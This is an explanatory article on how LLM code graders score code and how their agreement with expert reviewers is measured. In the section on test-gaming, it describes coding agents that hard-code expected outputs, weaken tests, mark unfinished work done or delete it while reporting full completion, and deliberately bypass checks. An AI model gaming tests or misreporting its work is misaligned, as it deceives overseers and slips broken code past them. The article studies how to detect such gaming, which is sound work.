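# Ordinal scoring scales for language-model code graders: calibration, score compression and agreement with humans

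## What a code grader reports: verdicts, levels and checklists

An LLM grader is a large language model prompted to assess code and return a score or a verdict. It may also assess the work of a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own. Developers and researchers use graders to compare models, pick the best of several candidate programs, supply rewards in training, and catch agents that cheat. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and it is recent. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies of it in software engineering up to August 2025, only one of them from 2023. Twenty-seven of the 42 graded generated code.

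Some code graders return pass or fail, some return a level on an ordered scale such as 0 to 5, and some return a list of yes/no findings that a program then adds up. The same code can look good in one form and bad in another. A grader's 4 also may not mean the same thing as an experienced reviewer's 4, and most of the difficulty with scoring scales comes from this difference.

### What the grader receives and returns

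He et al. describe a grader as a function. It takes the criteria, the item, optionally a reference solution, and an instruction to grade one item alone, compare two, or rank a list. It returns a result and, if wanted, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. Scoring scales apply to grading one item alone.

The item may be a function, a file, a diff (the lines that a change adds and removes), or something other than code. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build business software, sends its grader a rubric and one piece of evidence, which may be a listing of the codebase, a server's reply or a screenshot of the finished page. The grader returns an integer and a brief explanation. The surrounding software caps scores at the permitted maximum and drops the item from the total if it cannot parse the grader's reply.

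In one experiment that He and colleagues review, a grader had to tell correct Python solutions from incorrect ones. Letting it run code raised its agreement with the right answers from below 42% to about 72%. Giving a grader more information does not always help, though. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) show their grader the problem, the grading criteria and the final patch, but withhold the agent's reasoning and command log because earlier work had found that such reasoning can sway the verdict.

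Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) observe in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that the prompt usually contains the rubric, with either a numerical scale or a binary verdict. Both can also appear in the same reply, alongside other outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) requires a single reply with the probability that a contest submission will be accepted, a 1-to-5 score for the algorithm, another for robustness, and a short rationale.

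### Why use a grader when there are tests

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It is easy to repeat and its result is hard to dispute, but it checks only behavior, and only on the inputs its author thought of. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and collected evidence on how closely quality tracks correctness. On one set of C# tasks, the correlation between correctness and structural quality was 0.075, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Tests also stop separating strong models once nearly all of the models' solutions pass. By September 2026, the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited benchmark of bug fixes in real repositories.

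*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the coding company Cognition's benchmark in which models had to route all of a program's warnings through one new helper function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 called the helper for the first line and wrote the others straight to the error stream. The output is the same for now, so a test of the output passes, but if someone later changes where the helper writes, only the first line of those warnings will move. The project's maintainer would not merge such a patch, and FrontierCode fails it.

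A grader may still fail to measure what the tests miss. On one benchmark that Kadam cites, LLM readability scores correlated only weakly with human ratings, at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. A grader may also be unnecessary where the relevant property can be measured directly. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) measures traffic and restarts the affected service, instead of using a language model, to decide whether an agent has repaired a live system.

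### One function, four answers

Suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to a given limit, including the limit itself, and a model submits this:

```python
def sum_up_to(limit):
    """Return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to limit, inclusive."""
    total = 0
    for number in range(1, limit):
        total += number
    return total
```

The names are clear, and the comment describes the intention accurately. But Python's `range` stops one short of its second argument, so `sum_up_to(5)` returns 10 instead of 15. Changing `limit` to `limit + 1` in the loop fixes this.

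Four formats cover most of what graders return. A binary verdict is a pass/fail or yes/no judgment. A Likert-style score is a rating on a short numbered scale whose levels carry brief general labels, such as "somewhat useful". An anchored level is a scale level with a concrete description of the code that earns it. A criterion checklist is a list of separate yes/no requirements whose verdicts add up, with or without weights, to one score. For `sum_up_to`, plausible answers are:

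| Format | Answer |
|---|---|
| Binary verdict | Fail |
| Likert-style score, 1 to 5 | 4, "useful" |
| Anchored level, 0 to 5 | 2, "does not work yet; a small local change would repair it" |
| Criterion checklist, five items | Right sum for positive limits: no. Returns 0 for a limit of 0: yes. Clear names: yes. Comment matches the task: yes. No unrelated code: yes. Total 4 of 5 |

The Likert-style answer is the least certain of these, because another grader could say 3 or 2 without misreading the word "useful". The anchored answer follows *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which defines each level by the work a program still needs before release and places off-by-one errors at level 2.

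The wording of the levels can matter more than the range of numbers. *ICE-Score* (Zhuo, 2023), an early LLM grader for code, uses two scales that both run from 0 to 4. On the usefulness scale, level 3 is for a snippet that is helpful but needs slight changes, which fits `sum_up_to` well. The correctness scale defines only level 0, for code that fails all possible tests, and level 4, for code that passes them all. Since the function returns the wrong sum for every limit above zero, a strict reader would choose 0 or 1 for correctness.

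A checklist moves the judgment from the score into the rule for adding up. Raghavendra and colleagues give each item a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). With *s* equal to 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the score is the weighted share of items that the patch meets:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

If the five items for `sum_up_to` have weights 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the failed item is the one with weight 3, the score falls from 4/5 = 0.8 to 5/8 = 0.625. FrontierCode's maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, and a solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Under that rule, the same five findings would score 0 if the failed item were a blocker, so readers need to know the scoring rule to interpret a checklist score.

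### Levels have an order but no fixed distance

A scale of levels is ordinal, meaning that 4 is better than 3 but not by a known amount. On an interval scale such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 15 is as large as the step from 20 to 25. Labels such as "useful" and "very useful" don't define how far apart the levels are. Concrete anchors make levels easier to apply, but they don't make the steps equal. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, the step from 2 to 3 separates a broken program from a working one, while the step from 4 to 5 may require only better variable names.

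This matters when someone averages the scores. If a grader gives agent A's three programs 1, 5 and 5, and agent B's three programs 4, 4 and 4, the means are 3.67 and 4, so B is ahead. But if excellent code is worth much more than good code, the top level might count as 8 instead of 5. The levels stay in the same order, but the means become 5.67 and 4, and A is ahead. The scale doesn't determine which numbering is right. Anyone who reports the mean of the original scores is assuming that the levels are equally spaced, usually without saying so.

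The median avoids the assumption, since A's middle program is at the top level under either numbering, but it does not reflect A's failure. Reporting the share of programs at each level preserves the full distribution. The mean is safe in one situation, when A's share of programs at or above each level is at least as large as B's, because then no order-preserving numbering can put B ahead.

An ordinal scale remains ordinal, not interval, even when its scores are decimals. A score of 0.6 does not necessarily mean that the grader found twice as much of anything as a score of 0.3. Checklist totals also rely on the assumption that one must-have item is worth exactly three nice-to-have items.

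### Discrimination, severity shift and compression

A grader's scores can differ from those of experts in three ways that have little to do with one another. Take five invented programs, A to E, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Severe grader | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Compressing grader | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
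| Grader without discrimination | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |

(The means treat the steps as equal, which is harmless in an illustration.)

Discrimination is how well the scores rank better items above worse ones, regardless of the actual numbers. The severe grader and the compressing grader both discriminate perfectly, because whenever the experts score one program above another, these graders do too. The experts score the two programs differently in eight of the ten possible pairs. The last grader orders three of those eight pairs correctly, reverses three and ties two, which is no better than guessing. Its mean and range match the experts' exactly, so comparing averages would not reveal the problem.

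A grader shows a severity shift when it consistently scores above the experts (lenient) or below them (severe). The severe grader scores every program one level too low. Score compression occurs when a grader uses a narrower part of the scale than experts use on the same items. The compressing grader stays between 2 and 4 where the experts go from 1 to 5, so it scores the weak programs too high and the strong ones too low. When the scale has only a few whole-number levels, heavy compression also reduces discrimination. For example, a grader that answered 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 would no longer separate program C from A and B.

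A grader is calibrated if each of its scores means the same level of quality as when experts give it. A grader that orders items well is calibrated if it has neither a severity shift nor compression. Without good ordering, the absence of both is not enough. The last grader in the table has neither, yet it gives a 5 both to a program that the experts rate 5 and to one they rate 1.

Which property matters depends on the use. Discrimination is enough for choosing the best of several candidates. Raghavendra and colleagues had a model attempt each SWE-bench Verified problem 16 times and kept the patch with the highest checklist score. This solved 54.2% of the problems, against 39.6% for a random pick. Adding a constant to every score would not have changed which patches were kept. A rule such as "merge anything rated 4 or more" also depends on what a 4 means. A grader can do well on one property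 and poorly on the other. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that LLM graders ranked programs decently but scored them systematically too low.

### Test-gaming, and why suspicion gets its own score

Test-gaming is making tests pass without doing the task. If the only visible test checks that `sum_up_to(5)` equals 15, an agent can leave a faulty loop unfixed and add a line that returns 15 whenever the limit is 5. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) counts such hard-coded answers as gaming, along with edits that make the tests easier to pass. It treats heuristic solutions, which fit many test cases without solving the general problem, as a gray area. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the gray area by altering tests to contradict the written specification, so any pass must be gaming. GPT-5 passed 76% of one such set of repository tasks and 2.9%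 of a matching set of contest problems.

Hidden tests catch some of this gaming, but a solution can also fail them through ordinary error. In experiments by Gabor and colleagues, a few honest solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, for instance by missing an edge case, while three heuristic solutions passed all the tests, including the hidden ones.

A quality score has the same weakness, because an honest failure and a gamed result can be equally bad work. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) shows this with a small task outside coding, in which an agent reconciles delivery records. In each of three scripted runs, the agent reported full completion but had finished only half. One run contained honest mistakes, one marked unfinished orders as done, and one removed the unfinished orders from the list. No measure of completed work can distinguish the three. One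 of the study's prompts therefore has the grader score separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it manipulated the visible score, and only the second score can raise a flag. A suspicion score of this kind should be low for poor but honest work, though graders do not always achieve this. With a different prompt, a small model caught 13 of 14 gaming attempts but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures.

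*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 1,300 long coding runs a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The scale looks continuous but has anchors at three points: about 0 for honest engineering, about 0.3 for the first action that resembles an exploit, such as reading a solution file, and 0.85 or more for a deliberate bypass in the submitted work. By these cut-offs, 13.8% of runs contained at least an attempted exploit and 10.2% submitted a bypass. None of the 132 bypasses earned a reward, so a pass/fail result would not have distinguished them from honest failures. The rates are lower bounds because the audit misses gaming that leaves no trace.

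A grader can also give a binary verdict on gaming. The grading prompt in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) passes an agent that solved the task legitimately or did not achieve the reward at all, so an agent that tampers with the tests and still fails the task gets a pass. On the SWE-Marathon scale, the same agent would score at least 0.3 and count as a gaming attempt, so the gaming rates from the two schemes are not comparable.

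## How agreement between a grader and experts is measured

Researchers usually test a grader by having experts score the same code and comparing the two sets of scores. They can measure how close the scores are or how well the grader orders the items, and the two results can differ a lot. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, call the first agreement and the second reliability, which they define as the ability to tell items apart despite measurement error. In the medical literature they reviewed, authors used the two words interchangeably and seldom justified their choice of statistic.

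Ten invented patches, scored from 1 to 5, can show how the common statistics work. The experts' score for each patch pools several reviewers' ratings, for example by taking the median.

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Grader | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.3 |
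| Difference | +2 | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1.1 |

The grader is lenient and uses only the top three levels, but it never places a patch above one that the experts prefer.

### Matches and distances

Exact agreement is the share of items on which the two scores are identical, here 2 of 10, or 20%. Within-one agreement also counts scores one level apart, which gives 7 of 10, or 70%. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap in levels, whatever its direction. With eᵢ for the experts' score on patch i, gᵢ for the grader's and N for the number of patches:

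MAE = (|g₁ − e₁| + … + |g_N − e_N|) / N = 11/10 = 1.1

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the mean absolute error (MAE) by the range of the scale to compare scales of different lengths. A scale from 1 to 5 has a range of 4, so an MAE of 1.1 becomes a normalized error of 0.275.

These figures are easy to understand, but a useless grader can do well on them. A program that gave every patch a 3 without reading any code would have 30% exact agreement, 70% within-one agreement and an MAE of 1.0. It would equal or beat the grader on all three measures.

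### Cohen's kappa

Chance-corrected statistics address this problem. They compare the observed agreement with what would remain if someone shuffled the grader's scores and dealt them out to the patches at random. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language research, gives the formula for Cohen's kappa as:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed exact agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. To find pₑ for the ten patches, multiply the two raters' shares at each level and add up the products:

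| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' share | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Grader's share | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

So κ = (0.20 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = −0.01 / 0.79 ≈ −0.01. By this measure, the grader agrees with the experts no better than its own scores would if they were shuffled at random. The program that always gives a 3 has a κ of exactly 0.

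Agreement by chance can be defined in several ways, which Vanbelle and colleagues illustrate with dice. Both raters may roll a fair die, each may roll a die loaded to match their own scoring habits, or both may roll the same die, loaded to match their pooled habits. Cohen's kappa uses a separate loaded die for each rater. It therefore compares a lenient grader with an equally lenient guesser, so it only partly penalizes the leniency.

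Kappa can be higher for the grader whose pass rate is further from the reviewer's, even when two graders agree with the reviewer equally often. Suppose a reviewer passes 60 of 100 patches, and two graders each agree with the reviewer on 60 of the 100 verdicts. One grader passes 70 patches, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 and kappa is 0.13. The other passes only 30, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46 and kappa is 0.26.

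### Weighted kappa

Cohen's kappa treats a 4 in place of a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 in place of a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

κ_w = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average penalty over the actual pairs of scores, and Dₑ is the average penalty over every possible pairing of a grader score with an expert score. The penalty is the number of levels between the two scores with linear weights, or the square of that number with quadratic weights. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) also divides each squared gap by the largest possible one, but this divisor cancels out of the ratio Dₒ/Dₑ.

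On the ten patches, the grader is two levels off three times, one level off five times and right twice. The linear Dₒ is (3 × 2 + 5 × 1) / 10 = 1.1, and the quadratic Dₒ is (3 × 4 + 5 × 1) / 10 = 1.7. For Dₑ, take each score that the grader uses and find its average distance from all ten expert scores:

| Grader's score | Share of patches | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
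| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Average, weighted by share (Dₑ) | | 1.42 | 3.18 |

Linear weighted kappa is 1 − 1.1/1.42 ≈ 0.23, and quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 1.7/3.18 ≈ 0.47. The quadratic value is higher because random pairing produces some gaps of three and four levels, which squaring weights heavily, while the grader's actual errors never exceed two levels.

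*Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) gives a more concrete interpretation of each version. Linear weighted kappa is a weighted average of the ordinary kappas obtained by splitting the scale into pass and fail at each possible point. For the ten patches, those kappas are 0, 0, 0.14 and 0.55. Quadratic weighted kappa can be read as an intraclass correlation, a statistic explained below. Both versions assume equal steps between levels, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee.

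### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, but it works with any number of raters and with missing scores. It estimates chance agreement from all raters' scores pooled together. For two raters and unordered categories, alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa, although James describes them as equivalent. On the ten patches, the unordered alpha is −0.03 and kappa is −0.01.

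The ordinal version measures the distance between two levels by how many ratings lie between them. As *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains, one counts all the ratings at the levels in between, adds half of those at each end, and squares the result. In formula form, with n_c for the number of ratings at level c:

δ(c, k) = (n_c/2 + all ratings at levels between c and k + n_k/2)²

The twenty ratings of the ten patches comprise one 1, two 2s, four 3s, seven 4s and six 5s. The distance from 1 to 2 is therefore (0.5 + 1)² = 2.25, and the distance from 4 to 5 is (3.5 + 3)² = 42.25. These distances do not assume equal steps between levels, but they make a disagreement between two common levels count far more than one between two rare levels. Averaging over the patches gives Dₒ = 34.0. Dₑ is 61.4 if a rating can be randomly paired with itself, as in *Rating Roulette*, and 64.6 with Krippendorff's own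 correction, which excludes such pairs. Alpha is then 0.45 or 0.47, respectively. The difference shrinks as the sample grows.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. For absolute agreement between one grader and the pooled label, the formula that Li and colleagues use becomes:

ICC(A,1) = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + MS_E + (2/N)(MS_R − MS_E))

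The three mean squares measure the variation between items (MS_I = 1.92), the variation between the two raters' averages (MS_R = 6.05) and the remaining variation (MS_E = 0.27). The result is 0.49.

The consistency version of the ICC leaves out the term for the raters' averages, so leniency doesn't affect it. It gives 0.75 for the same patches. A third version, which estimates the reliability of the two scores averaged together, gives 0.66. If a paper reports "an ICC of 0.75" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether the grader's scores were at the right level.

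### Rank correlations

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line, wherever that line lies. It is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, or 0.74 / (1.25 × 0.64) ≈ 0.93 for the ten patches.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks, with tied items sharing their average rank. The experts' ranks are 1, 2.5, 2.5, 5, 5, 5, 7.5, 7.5, 9.5 and 9.5. The grader's ranks are 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 8.5, 8.5, 8.5 and 8.5. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.92.

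Kendall's τ looks at pairs of items. Of the 45 possible pairs of patches, the experts score the two patches differently in 39 and the grader in 29. All 29 are in the experts' order. The version that adjusts for ties, τ-b, is the number of pairs in the same order (C) minus the number in opposite orders (D), divided by the geometric mean of the two counts of untied pairs:

τ-b = (C − D) / √(39 × 29) = 29 / 33.6 ≈ 0.86

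The grader gives the same score to both items in each of the other ten pairs that the experts distinguish. Score compression causes this loss of discrimination, which is hard to see from the Spearman correlation of 0.92.

### Why the figures diverge

| Statistic | Ten patches | Does a severity shift change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 20% | Yes |
| Within-one agreement | 70% | Not reliably; a pure shift of one level still gives 100% |
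| Mean absolute error | 1.1 | Yes, but it does not give the direction |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.01 | Yes, though the chance correction partly offsets it |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.23 | Yes |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.47 | Yes |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.47 | Yes |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.49 | Yes |
| Pearson's r | 0.93 | No |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.92 | No |
| Kendall's τ-b | 0.86 | No |

The distance from 0.93 to 0.47 has two causes, which a second formula for quadratic weighted kappa separates:

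κ_q = 2 × covariance / (experts' variance + grader's variance + squared difference in means)

For the ten patches this is 1.48 / (1.56 + 0.41 + 1.21) = 0.47. The last term in the denominator is the square of the 1.1-level severity shift, and without it the result would be 0.75. The rest of the drop, from 0.93 to 0.75, comes from compression, since the grader's scores have about half the experts' standard deviation.

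A grader can have a good quadratic weighted kappa and still score consistently higher or lower than the experts. The severe grader in the first section scored each of five programs exactly one level below the experts. Its exact agreement is 0% and its Cohen's kappa is 0, but its quadratic weighted kappa is 0.86, because one level is small compared with the spread of the programs' scores. The mean signed difference (the grader's mean minus the experts') shows such a shift directly, but few summaries of agreement include it.

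Studies of LLM graders increasingly report both correlation and agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation as a first screen and then computes kappa, because scores can be linearly related without agreeing. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, adds the absolute error because a judge that is stricter or more lenient than human graders by a constant amount can correlate highly with them even when its scores are far from theirs. The code graders that Wang and colleagues tested had a similar fault.

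### When nearly every item gets the same score

Chance correction has an awkward side effect when one score dominates. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two tax-law experts rated 28 summaries written by a language model. On the quality of the writing, the published averages and agreement rates imply this table:

| | Second expert: 4 | Second expert: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
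| First expert: 5 | 2 | 22 | 24 |
| Total | 2 | 26 | 28 |

The experts match exactly on 22 of 28 summaries (78.6%) and are never more than one level apart. But chance agreement is (24/28)(26/28) + (4/28)(2/28) = 0.806, so kappa is (0.786 − 0.806) / (1 − 0.806) = −0.11. Krippendorff's alpha is −0.10. If the 22 matches had been eleven 4s and eleven 5s, with the six disagreements split evenly, kappa would have been 0.57.

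When one rater gives every item the same score, observed and expected agreement are equal, so kappa is 0 however often the raters match. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two raters who agreed on 13 of 14 items.

Researchers disagree about which agreement statistic to trust. *From Judgments to Issues* favors Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.98 for the table above. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) instead considers kappa the more trustworthy figure in a similar case, where agreement was 95.1%, agreement expected by chance was 93.0% and kappa was 0.29.

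The two tax-law experts gave similar scores, which a kappa of −0.11 does not reflect. But a program that answered 5 for every summary would match the first expert on 24 of 28, more often than the second expert did, and its AC2 would be 0.99. A high AC2 on such data is therefore no evidence that a rater can tell good work from bad, because the data contain too little bad work to test this. Adding weaker items to the sample would help, but the resulting coefficient would describe that sample and not the grader's everyday workload, since reliability depends on how varied the items are, as Vanbelle and colleagues point out.

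The skew can also come from the grader. İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, asked three models whether surgical studies should report each of 166 items, and compared the answers with those of a panel of surgeons. Exact agreement was nearly the same for all three models, from 50.6% to 51.8%, but linear weighted kappa ranged from 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.08 for GPT-5.2. İyigün and colleagues conclude that kappa cannot be interpreted here, partly because grouping the models' five answers into three categories differently changed which model came first. That is a good reason not to rank the models by kappa, but it seems a weaker reason to ignore the low values, since GPT-5.2 put 95.8% of its answers in the top two levels and also had the lowest rank correlation with the panel, 0.57.

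High raw agreement can therefore make a grader look much better than it is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers, and found that exact agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. The best judge had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, which implies that chance alone would give about 69% agreement. Chance agreement that high suggests skewed labels, although the paper attributes the gap to balanced labels, which would lower chance agreement.

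### Verbal labels and small samples

Many papers describe kappa using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these boundaries. The label also depends on the weights. Agreement on the ten patches is fair with linear weights and moderate with quadratic ones. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, one set of ratings has a linear kappa of 0.58 ("moderate") and a quadratic kappa of 0.74 ("substantial"). *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* warns against using the same bands for every weighting scheme.

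Agreement coefficients also depend on the number of levels in the scale. If two raters each choose the right level 85% of the time, with all levels equally common and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, their unweighted kappa is 0.49 on two levels, 0.60 on three and 0.66 on five. The label for their agreement changes from "moderate" to "substantial" although their accuracy stays the same. AC2 also depends on levels that nobody uses, because its weights are based on the full scale. In a study of cellulite grading from infrared images, AC2 was 0.949 when calculated over all five grades and 0.786 when calculated over only the three that occurred.

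Small samples add further uncertainty. Leaving out one of the ten patches changes quadratic weighted kappa to between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the patch, and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 0.7. For exact agreement, 2 matches out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%. Two graders with kappas of 0.4 and 0.5 on a sample this size may well be equally good.

The usual way to obtain an interval is the bootstrap, which involves drawing many samples of the same size from the data, with replacement, recomputing the statistic for each and taking the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Related items should be resampled together, or the interval will usually be too narrow. *From Judgments to Issues* resamples whole court judgments instead of single legal issues, and a study with several patches for each programming task should resample whole tasks.

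A confidence interval covers only sampling error. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) compared an LLM grader with an expert on 100 answers to students' questions about their code, scored from 0 to 5. Exact agreement was 55%, agreement within one point was 92%, linear weighted kappa was 0.66 and Spearman's ρ was 0.80. With 100 answers, the sampling error on exact agreement is about ten percentage points either way. But Van Mullem and colleagues had also used those answers to refine the grader's prompt, so agreement on new answers may be lower, and an interval computed from the same data would not show by how much.

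### What to report

The full table of expert scores against grader scores is the most useful result to publish for an ordinal grader, because readers can compute almost everything else from it. Exact and within-one agreement are summaries of the table that anyone can follow. The mean signed difference shows the severity shift, the MAE shows the typical size of an error, and comparing the standard deviations of the two sets of scores shows compression. Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ-b measures discrimination, and τ-b is the better choice when a grader produces many ties.

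One chance-corrected coefficient for absolute agreement should accompany these. Quadratic weighted kappa, ordinal alpha and the absolute-agreement ICC had nearly the same value for the ten patches, so reporting all three adds little. Alpha is the natural choice when there are several raters or missing scores. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends giving both linear and quadratic kappa for two complete sets of scores, which also shows readers how much the result depends on the weights. Each reported value needs a confidence interval and, where several experts rated the code, the matched human baseline beside it.

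A binary grader needs a different set. Its results fit into four counts: true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN). For a grader that looks for test-gaming, a positive is a flagged run. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of innocent ones that it leaves alone. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is Pearson's correlation between the two sets of yes/no answers:

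Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Two detectors show why a report needs all three: a program in *From Judgments to Issues* that removes invented legal citations, and the small gaming detector from Kezendirane's study.

| | Citation filter | Gaming detector |
|---|---|---|
| TP, FN, FP, TN | 29, 2, 7, 226 | 13, 1, 20, 15 |
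| Accuracy | 97% | 57% |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 93% |
| Specificity | 97% | 43% |
| MCC | 0.85 | 0.34 |

The two would look equally good on sensitivity alone. Accuracy separates them, but it is misleading when positives are rare, since a filter that never flagged anything would still be right about 88% of the citations. Sensitivity and specificity should be reported together because the two kinds of error have different consequences. A missed case of gaming can put a bad patch into use or reward cheating in training, while a false alarm discredits honest work. The MCC combines all four counts into one number, which a grader cannot raise by always giving the more common answer.

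The MCC depends on how common positives are. If only 1% of citations were invented, a filter with the same sensitivity and specificity would have an MCC of about 0.46, and only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. A binary report should therefore state the share of real positives in the sample or give the four counts.

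## Pass/fail or several levels: what the number of categories changes

A pass/fail grader doesn't record differences among passing programs or among failing ones. A five-level scale records some of those differences, but it has four boundaries instead of one, and the grader can put a program on the wrong side of any of them. The choice depends on how much the differences matter and whether the grader can detect them.

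### What levels keep

Under pass/fail grading, `sum_up_to` from the first section fails, as an empty file would, even though changing one expression would fix it. An anchored scale can put `sum_up_to` and the empty file at different levels. It can also separate a program with poor variable names from one that deletes the user's data.

Failing patches from real coding agents differ in this way too. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) used weighted yes/no checklists to score 7,291 patches that fifteen systems had submitted to SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests had marked 3,606 of them unresolved. Among these, the mean checklist score was 0.47 for patches that passed none of the tests they were meant to fix, 0.72 for those that passed some, and 0.68 for those that passed all of them but broke other behavior.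 Ranking the fifteen systems by the checklist scores of their failing patches alone gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of tasks they solved (Spearman correlation 0.97). A correct pass/fail grader would give every failing patch the same score, so it could not produce such a ranking.

A scale with several levels is most useful when nearly everything would fail a pass/fail test. *RMA* (2026), which describes a system for research-level mathematical proofs, compares weakened versions of the system on a scale from 0 to 10 because most of them fail under pass/fail grading.

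Extra levels help only if the grader can tell them apart. When GPT-4 graded answers on a 1-to-10 scale for the 2024 benchmark ELITR-Bench, its scores fell into only three groups that differed in human ratings, according to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026).

### What a single boundary gains

A binary grader needs one definition, such as "a maintainer would merge this patch as it stands". Experts can discuss that definition until they agree on it, which is harder to do for every level of a scale. The decision to merge is also binary, so a pass/fail verdict applies to it directly, while a score of 3 needs a cut-off first.

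Errors are also easier to audit with a binary verdict, which can be wrong in only two ways, by passing bad code or failing good code. A five-level score can be wrong in 20 ways (four wrong scores for each correct one). *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends publishing the rates of false acceptance and false rejection for each checklist item, which shows where a grader is too lenient or too strict.

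Results on code don't support the claim in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading rubrics, that yes/no checks remove ambiguity of interpretation altogether. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports a benchmark in which twelve models reviewed correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. They all answered the same kind of yes/no question but evidently applied very different standards. A binary grader can be as severe or lenient as any other, and a single verdict doesn't show which.

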